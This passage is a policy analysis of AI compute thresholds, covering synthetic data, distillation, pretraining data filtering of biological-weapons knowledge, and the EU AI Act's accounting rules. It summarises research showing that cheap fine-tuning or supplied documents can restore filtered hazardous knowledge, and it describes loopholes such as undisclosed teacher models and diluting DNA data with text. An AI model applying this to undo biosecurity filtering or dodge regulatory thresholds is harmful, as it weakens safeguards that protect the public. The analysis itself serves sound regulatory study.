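Besides filtering and mixing existing text, a developer can train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by an AI model. Some of the compute behind the new model's abilities then went into the model that wrote the text. In distillation, a student model trains on text or predictions produced by a strong teacher model. The teacher's developer may have used a lot of compute to find out how to solve a class of problems. A student that learns from the finished solutions skips most of that search, so its own operation count understates what it can do.

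How much of a teacher model's ability passes to a student depends on the kind of data the teacher produces. Rewritten web pages seem to transfer little of that ability, while worked solutions transfer a lot and take almost no compute to produce.

### Rewriting web pages

A developer gives a language model a web page and an instruction, such as to restate the page as questions and answers. The developer then trains a new model on the result, usually alongside original pages. The facts come from the page, and the rewriting model supplies clearer wording and a more useful layout.

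Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to measure the effect of synthetic data. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than original text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than the original. The comparison favors rewriting because the original pages were unfiltered, and a good filter would have removed much of the same low-quality text. It also measures loss, not test scores.

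In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a tougher baseline, the strong filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline from 2024. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens and trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, half of them rewritten. DCLM-Baseline gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. Rewriting pages as math word problems with step-by-step solutions raised the average to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.8. Of eight rewriting instructions from earlier work, only one clearly beat DCLM-Baseline.

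The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about 1 billion parameters. Pages rewritten by a 27-billion-parameter model gave a score of 14.8, below the 15.3 from a 1-billion-parameter model. Some of these gaps may be noise. With students of 2.9 billion parameters, the score went from 16.0 to 14.8 to 16.4 as the rewriter grew from 1 to 4 to 12 billion. But students of four sizes all showed no steady gain from larger rewriters, and Kang and colleagues likewise found a 70-billion-parameter rewriter no better than one with 8 billion. If a larger teacher doesn't help, the student can't be benefiting much from the extra compute used to train that teacher.

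*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger benefits: models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than models trained on an Nvidia synthetic dataset. Its publisher, DatologyAI, sells data curation and has a commercial interest in the result. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of BeyondWeb's rewriting instructions and scored 13.7 and 13.0, no better than DCLM-Baseline, though the instructions are only part of the company's recipe.

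Rewriting also costs little for large students. A teacher with Nₜ parameters performs about 2Nₜ operations for each token it writes, because it predicts without adjusting its parameters. If it writes G tokens for a student with Nₛ parameters that reads Dₛ tokens in total, then

compute for writing ÷ compute for training the student = (G/Dₛ) × Nₜ/(3Nₛ)

When a 7-billion-parameter rewriter supplies a third of a 1-billion-parameter student's tokens, generating those tokens adds 78 percent to the student's training compute. For a student of 289 billion parameters, about the size that reaches the EU threshold at 20 tokens per parameter, generating the same share with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter adds less than 0.04 percent. Reading the source pages roughly doubles that figure, which is still negligible. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the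 same trend in practice. The share of total compute used to make the data fell from 26.7 to 19.2 percent as the student grew from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

For a regulator, rewriting training data resembles filtering it, since rewriting is cheap and the methods are public. Niklaus and colleagues released 486 billion rewritten tokens for anyone to use. Most of the gain should therefore appear as drift over time in the capability reached with a given amount of compute.

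### Writing textbooks

A model can also write new material from a list of topics. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. Its developers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on them. The only training data not generated by a model was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, took this much further. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team picked passages from web pages, books and code, and prompted models in several steps to turn them into exercises, discussions and reasoning problems. A model then criticised and revised the drafts, and the team ran generated code against tests. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40 percent were synthetic and another 15 percent were rewritten web pages.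 Each group had only about 290 billion distinct tokens, so phi-4 trained on the synthetic text nearly 14 times over. In the team's smaller trials, repeating synthetic text 12 times raised MMLU scores more than repeating it 4 times and using fresh web pages for the rest.

The finished model beat its main teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 56 to 51 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 80 to 75 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also did well on mathematics contests held in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting its training data, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain its performance. A student model can outperform its teacher because developers select and check its training data.

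Much of phi-4's improvement on MATH over its predecessor, phi-3-medium, probably came from post-training, which also relied on synthetic examples. Phi-4's success therefore doesn't show how much synthetic pretraining data helped. The two models are the same size and have nearly the same design. Phi-3-medium scored 45 percent on MATH, 36 points below phi-4. After pretraining alone, the gap was only 9 points, though that test used different prompts.

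Models trained on textbook-style data are weaker on facts. A 13-billion-parameter model that the phi-4 team trained on synthetic text alone beat phi-3-medium on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Textbooks generated with simpler recipes do even worse. Kang and colleagues found that training on them alone gave notably higher loss than training on unfiltered web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than the web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage appeared to shrink as models grew.

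### Copying worked solutions

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest demonstration that one model's abilities can be transferred to others with little compute. It trained its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then collected about 800,000 examples, mostly problems with R1's full reasoning and answers, and trained six smaller open models on them for two or three passes.

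The team compared one of the six, a 32-billion-parameter model, with a model of the same size and family trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. On AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics contest for school students, the distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems and the reinforcement-learning model solved 47.0 percent. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. The distilled model also led by 17 points on a programming test and by 7 on GPQA, a science test. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. These tests cover mathematics, science and code, so they don't show that the distilled models gained as much in other areas.

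Distillation took very little compute. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating the examples took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting discarded attempts. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the EU threshold. By comparison, pretraining R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND shortcut. By DeepSeek's own figures, generating the examples took 5,000 of the 147,000 processor hours spent on developing R1 from its base model.

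A rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data would add almost nothing to the student's total in this case, because nearly all the relevant compute went into training the teacher. The student still needed a capable base model, and the DeepSeek team cautions that surpassing the best existing models may require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Matching probabilities

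In ordinary pretraining, the only target after "the cat sat on the" is the next word in the text, say "mat". A teacher model can instead supply a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40 percent for "mat" and 15 percent for "floor", and the student model adjusts its parameters to match all of these probabilities. They hold more information than a single word, so the student can learn more from each token.

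Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this method at Apple with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their cost formula, with the usual shortcuts for operations per token, is

total = 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

The compute for distillation has three terms: the student's training, the teacher's predictions on every token the student reads, and the teacher's own training on Dₜ tokens. The comparison between distillation and ordinary training used different rules for which terms to include.

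If the teacher model already exists or will also serve other purposes, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training catches up. If the budget must also cover training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a better result. Past some point, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can no longer match its predictions.

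This result is a good argument for compute thresholds. Distillation lets a developer reuse compute but doesn't remove the need for it, so the teacher's and student's combined compute would still track ability reasonably well. However, the evidence covers loss on web text in fairly small models and may not carry over to worked solutions.

### Model collapse

The savings from synthetic data would be limited if training on model output always did damage. A model under-represents rare words, facts and styles in its output, so a successor trained on that output has even fewer examples to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result of repeating this over many generations model collapse. Other researchers replied that mixing in real data prevents collapse, and that developers keep using human text when they train new models.

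The reply has fairly good support for a single generation. Some theorists had warned that even 1 percent synthetic data could cause collapse, and supported the warning with an experiment on a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten pages, and projected that mixtures would reach a lower minimum loss than web text alone. Their textbook-style data did raise the loss in the way that collapse theories predict, especially in small datasets, so the type of synthetic text matters as well as the presence of human text. Kang and colleagues didn't test repeated generations, so a slow loss of variety across the web remains possible.

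Checking the output should also help. When a developer runs generated code and discards the programs that fail, the test results add information that the teacher model's raw text lacked. Model collapse therefore seems unlikely to prevent low-compute distillation, at least for developers who mix and check their data carefully.

### One student, many totals

Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs and train the student, but that policies typically count only the student's training. The EU's law also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

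Training a student model the size of phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, would take 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating 10¹² of those tokens with a 400-billion-parameter teacher model would take 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹², or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the teacher on 20 tokens per parameter would take another 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
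|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Student's training and all the writing | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| Student's training, all the writing and the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 208% |
| Student's training and a tenth of the writing | 9.2 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Student's training, a tenth of the writing and a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 28% |

The student has the same abilities in every row, yet the highest compute total is about 25 times the lowest. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities would change the figures again, because the teacher would have to process all 10¹³ tokens. That would use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the student's total to 88 percent of the threshold, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher.

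The rows with tenths apply when ten students share the dataset. Dividing the teacher's compute among them is fair for accounting purposes, since the teacher wrote the text only once. But a student learns just as much from a dataset that nine others also use, so a total meant to predict ability should include the full amount for each student. Division also makes the totals unstable, because each new student would lower the totals of earlier ones, and a developer can't know in advance how many will follow.

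If the student's developer downloads the dataset for free, its own compute is only 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, although the student is identical to one whose developer generated the text itself. A rule could still add the 8 × 10²³ FLOP that someone else used to generate the text, but only if the publisher had recorded which model wrote the text and how much it wrote.

### Compute that the developer can't see

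Even a developer that wants to report everything will run into gaps, one of which is discarded text. The phi-4 team had a model answer each collected question several times, then dropped questions whose answers all agreed (too easy) or were entirely inconsistent (too hard or unclear). If the teacher in the worked example writes five drafts for every one that the developer keeps, writing takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²³. With twelve drafts, the student's training and the writing together exceed 10²⁵. One could argue for leaving out rejected drafts because the student never trains on them, or for counting them because the selection improves the text that remains.

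Developers also buy text through an API, an online service that returns a model's answers for a fee. The buyer knows how many tokens it received but often not the size of the model. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so any such estimate has to rely on a guess about it. The 25 percent figure would imply that GPT-4o has about 180 billion active parameters, if it wrote all 580 billion synthetic and rewritten tokens once and the team discarded nothing. Buyers can also misjudge compute when the model's size is published. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so a buyer who calculated compute from the larger number would overstate it about 18-fold.

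The compute behind synthetic text is even harder to count when the text comes from web pages of unknown origin. The DeepSeek team says that it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. But it noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. A developer has no practical way to trace such text to particular models, let alone add up the operations used to generate it.

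### Attempts to repair the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods as forms of model reuse. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. They also describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled student that falls below the threshold.

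Their tenfold figure is a rough upper estimate. For distillation, it rests largely on students about a tenth of their teacher's size, but the size difference doesn't show that the students are equally capable. Their direct comparison of performance against training compute shows a 60 percent saving, or a 2.5-fold reduction. For a narrow skill such as contest mathematics, the R1 students' results suggest the saving can be much larger.

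One of two proposed remedies is to regulate every student model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This would address undisclosed teachers if the regulator could find out about them. It would also cover many small models, including those that hobbyists train on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot. It would not have covered the models distilled from R1 if R1's total compute was below 10²⁵ FLOP, as seems likely from the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in its pretraining.

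The alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse other models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. In the worked example, the student's own training used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would exceed the lower threshold only if the compute used to write its training data were also counted. A tenfold cut is therefore a smaller change than it sounds. It also applies the same lower threshold whether a model is trained on rewritten pages, which pass on little of a teacher's ability, or on worked solutions, which pass on a lot.

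Epoch AI also notes that the usual counts leave out the compute developers spend on reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Some training compute improves a model more than the same amount used elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That comparison assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Epoch AI concludes that periodic changes to the threshold are unlikely to be enough, because nobody understands well how these uses of compute combine.

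It doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds, and its reasons are much the same as Heim and Koessler's. Someone also has to train the teacher model, and a threshold can apply to that training run if the law covers models that aren't released outside the company.

Compute is easy to count for a single training run, but not for a student model and everything it learned from. Adding the teacher's compute would make the total a better indicator of the student's ability, but other companies hold those figures, or nobody recorded them. For many models, legislators currently have no measure that is both simple to verify and accounts for distillation.

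## How training data decides which dangerous abilities a model has

A developer's choice of training data affects which abilities a model acquires, as well as how much compute it needs to acquire them. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models with the same scores on general tests, yet one model may contain a good deal of knowledge about dangerous biology and the other almost none. A threshold based on either compute or general capability would treat the two models alike.

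General capability means average performance across many subjects, which is what broad exams such as MMLU measure. A regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know about one narrow field, and a model can do badly there with hardly any effect on its average. The compute multiplier therefore needs a separate value, q(f), for each field f:

ability in field f with compute C = ability in field f of a reference model with compute q(f) × C

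If developers leave virology out of the training data, q can fall far below 1 for virology while staying near 1 for history or programming.

### Leaving a subject out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. They trained one on ordinary web text. For the others, they removed documents on topics related to biological weapons and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

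The strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main run. For the last 50 billion tokens, the team also tried a less strict version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, so the filtered and unfiltered models have nearly identical operation counts.

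The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 percent on the original test without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall overall.

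Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. The company describes this as a 33 percent reduction because the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model's accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall, so the result is a poor guide to what filtering would do to a frontier model.

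In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the effect of filtering training data in terms of compute. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, it matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Scores on science and other subjects held up, except for a slight drop in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

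The 7,000-fold figure needs some caution because it probably depends on extending the baseline curve below the smallest model, as the runs appear to span less than a thousandfold range of compute. The thirtyfold figure is still enough to cause problems for a compute threshold. If it held at frontier scale, a filtered model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would know only as much medicine as an ordinary model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, but would match other 10²⁶ FLOP models on most other subjects.

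Extra compute doesn't make up for the missing data. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widened as models grew, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses, then tested how well the models' predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both. The team trained each model only once and had just 31 sets of viral measurements, so the exact ratio between the two viral gains is uncertain.

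Developers already differ in what they remove from training data. OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). The developers of Beam, a language model from late 2026, removed personal data and adult content but deferred detectors for specific harms to future models, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

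### How durable the gap is

Anyone who can download a model can train it further on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the biology their filter had targeted. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

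The whole attack still uses only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. The WMDP tests and their accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

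That reply doesn't help much with protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost performance on their main tests with at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which cost under $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

Developers can also make the gap harder to close. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically interrupted pretraining to make the model actively worse at predicting it. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical articles as one trained with filtering alone. If catching up after filtering alone costs under $100, a twentyfold increase matters to a hobbyist but won't stop a well-organised group.

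Users can supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks by putting it in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. The team adds that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so a model that only repeats it gives limited extra help.

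### Knowledge and general skill

Filtering seems to work on knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but it has done less to change behaviour. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into harmful answers, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such text to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge because a scientific fact appears in few places, while a model can pick up rudeness or a tendency to comply from almost any text.

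By the same reasoning, filtering should do little to prevent cyberattacks, though none of these experiments tested it. A developer could delete published accounts of break-ins, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as repairing one, and developers work hard to improve that understanding. Apple's BETR paper makes a similar distinction between knowledge and skill.

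When a danger comes from general skill, a developer can't easily remove it from a strong model, and training compute remains a fair guide to it. This supports compute thresholds, but compute is a much worse guide to dangers that depend on specialised knowledge.

When a model trained on filtered data exceeds the threshold but stays on the company's own servers, defenders can also rightly point out that it is only a false positive, which later testing would expose. If the developer releases the parameters, a reassuring test result is accurate only until someone trains the model further, which adds less than half a percent to the operation count.

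The more worrying error is to miss a model that falls far below the threshold but whose developer concentrated on hazardous data. US policymakers tried once to address this.

### A lower threshold for biological data

Executive Order 14110, which introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the sequences of genes and proteins (Federal Register, 2023). Under the order's interim rules, developers who used more than 10²³ operations to train such a model had to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests.

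The clause gives no reason for the figure, but the reasoning is easy to infer. The order's definition of a dual-use model includes models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Models trained on biological sequences raise a further worry. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that chatbots mainly help novices reach what experts already know, while some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible.

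These tools also take little compute to train. Soon after the order was issued, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one purely biological model above 10²³ FLOP, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B at 6 × 10²³, and more than a dozen between 10²² and 10²³. The largest runs have since reached about 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would miss all of these models, while one of 10²³ would catch the largest of them but also ordinary language models as modest as Chinchilla and phi-4.

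### Evo 2 against the threshold

Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The 6ND approximation puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2 percent of the general one. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is so close to the biological threshold that an approximate formula can't settle whether the model exceeds it.

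Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. The model predicts the DNA of those viruses poorly. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, its predictions did not correlate with measured fitness, although its predictions for bacterial and human proteins are competitive with those of the best models. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model returned random DNA when users asked for the excluded viruses.

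Evo 2 is therefore near the top of its field by operation count, but at release it was close to useless for one of the things the order's drafters feared. The count would have been the same if the team had included the viruses and trained on the same number of tokens.

It may still have been right for the threshold to cover Evo 2. The team published the model's parameters, code and training data, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which further training on excluded genomes improved some of the abilities in question. Nobody knows how close this brought Evo 2 to an unfiltered version, because no unfiltered version exists. Requiring developers to report a model like this seems proportionate, but requiring them to restrict it would be harder to justify from training compute alone.

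### Errors in both directions

A threshold for biological data covers many harmless models, because most biological sequences have nothing to do with disease. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, about 2 percent of the entries come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease.

In Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, tests would clear the harmless models, but this works badly for biological design tools. An evaluator can test a chatbot by checking whether it reveals known information. Halstead explains that testing a biological design tool properly might require designing a new virus and then making it, which would be dangerous and expensive. He suggests that governments start by reviewing what published research already shows about each tool.

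The threshold also misses models that can predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The largest unfiltered protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment could do this to some extent, and Evo 2 could not. Yet the protein model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a seventeenth of the threshold and about 1/400 of Evo 2's total. The two teams used different tests, and neither test measures the ability to cause harm, but ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order for predicting these effects. Epoch AI concludes from its survey that progress in biological models depends more on data availability and quality than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

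The word "primarily" leaves another gap. Galactica, a language model, was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, mostly on text but also on protein and gene databases. Halstead counts it among the models above the threshold, but Epoch AI thinks the threshold probably doesn't apply, because biological data made up less than half of its training material. A developer could deliberately use this gap by adding text. Suppose Evo 2's makers had added 9.4 trillion tokens of ordinary text to their 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. Training would have taken twice the compute, about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have included all the same genomes. If "primarily" means more than half of the tokens, the 10²³ threshold would no longer apply, and the model would fall below the next one, at 10²⁶.

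A separate threshold for biological models is still better than one threshold for all models, because no single number suits both biological models and chatbots. Its weakness is that "biological" describes the format of the data, while the risk depends on a small part of the content. A rule could apply the lower threshold to any model trained on hazardous sequences from a defined list, whatever else was in its training data. The lower threshold would then cover the diluted version of Evo 2 but not most protein models.

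Such a rule would be harder to check than an operation count, though, because a cloud company can't see which genomes a customer left out of its training data. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining data. Even if a developer truthfully reports that it filtered its data, the filter may not have worked. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues added a second check, using the classifier that had scored best in their trials, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous knowledge.

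## The compute thresholds of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no counterpart to the American threshold for biological data. Its strictest duties for model developers apply only to general-purpose models, and a single threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP identifies most of the models those duties cover. Legally, a model belongs to the strictly regulated class because of its capability, and compute is only evidence of that. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has several ways to correct a model's classification when its compute is a poor guide to its capability. How well those corrections handle differences in training data depends largely on who has to start them.

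### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily check whether a model meets this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

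The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because that is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The only example below the threshold has the most parameters, 3.8 billion, but it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while two smaller models were trained on 36 trillion. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not considered general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model can be considered general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

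Evo 2, a DNA model, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but it doesn't meet the indicator because it doesn't generate language, images or video. It probably isn't a general-purpose model either, since it is specialized in one field. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk under the Act, so these rules mostly don't cover biological design tools, whatever their training data contains.

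Developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

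### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

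Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring the total through later training and updates.

A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises developers to add any other information relevant to capability, including "data curation and processing techniques". It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The developer's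 duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

Poor training data can therefore help get a model out of the class, but no equivalent procedure brings in a model with excellent data. The Commission reads Article 51 to mean that a model enters the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet only compute currently triggers notification. The developer of an unusually efficient model would have to conclude for itself that the model matches the best in the world, and take on the extra duties without being asked.

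The Commission can close this gap by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the compute used for training
- the types of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability
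- the number of business users and other registered users

Data quality is thus an explicit criterion in the law, but the annex's only measure of the data set is the number of tokens, which captures size alone. To judge quality directly, officials would need to know how the developer filtered its text and compare that method with others. Benchmark results are much easier to obtain and will probably decide most cases. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

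The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators to it, through a delegated act. The Act gives the Commission the power to adopt such measures itself, without a new law. The stated purpose is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve.

### What goes into the total

The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, includes compute used for methods meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the exceptions exclude a good deal of it.

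Four outside researchers had recommended a narrower total in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. One of them was Heim, who co-wrote the earlier defence of compute thresholds. The study does not represent the Commission's views.

| Compute used for | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
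|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded text | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Leave out | Leave out if the teacher is fixed |
| Training reward models | Leave out | Generally leave out |
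| Failed experiments and safety tests | Leave out | Leave out |

Under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, a developer must count the compute used to generate samples it later rejects. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is a sensible practical reason, but the exemption means the same student model can have different compute totals depending on where its training text came from. In the earlier accounting example, the student reaches 16 percent of the threshold with privately generated text and 8 percent with the same text from a public source. With enough rejected drafts, the private total would exceed the threshold, while the public total would stay at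 8 percent. A company near the threshold might therefore gain by publishing its dataset, which would give every competitor the same material. The guidelines don't specify whether the data has to be public before training begins.

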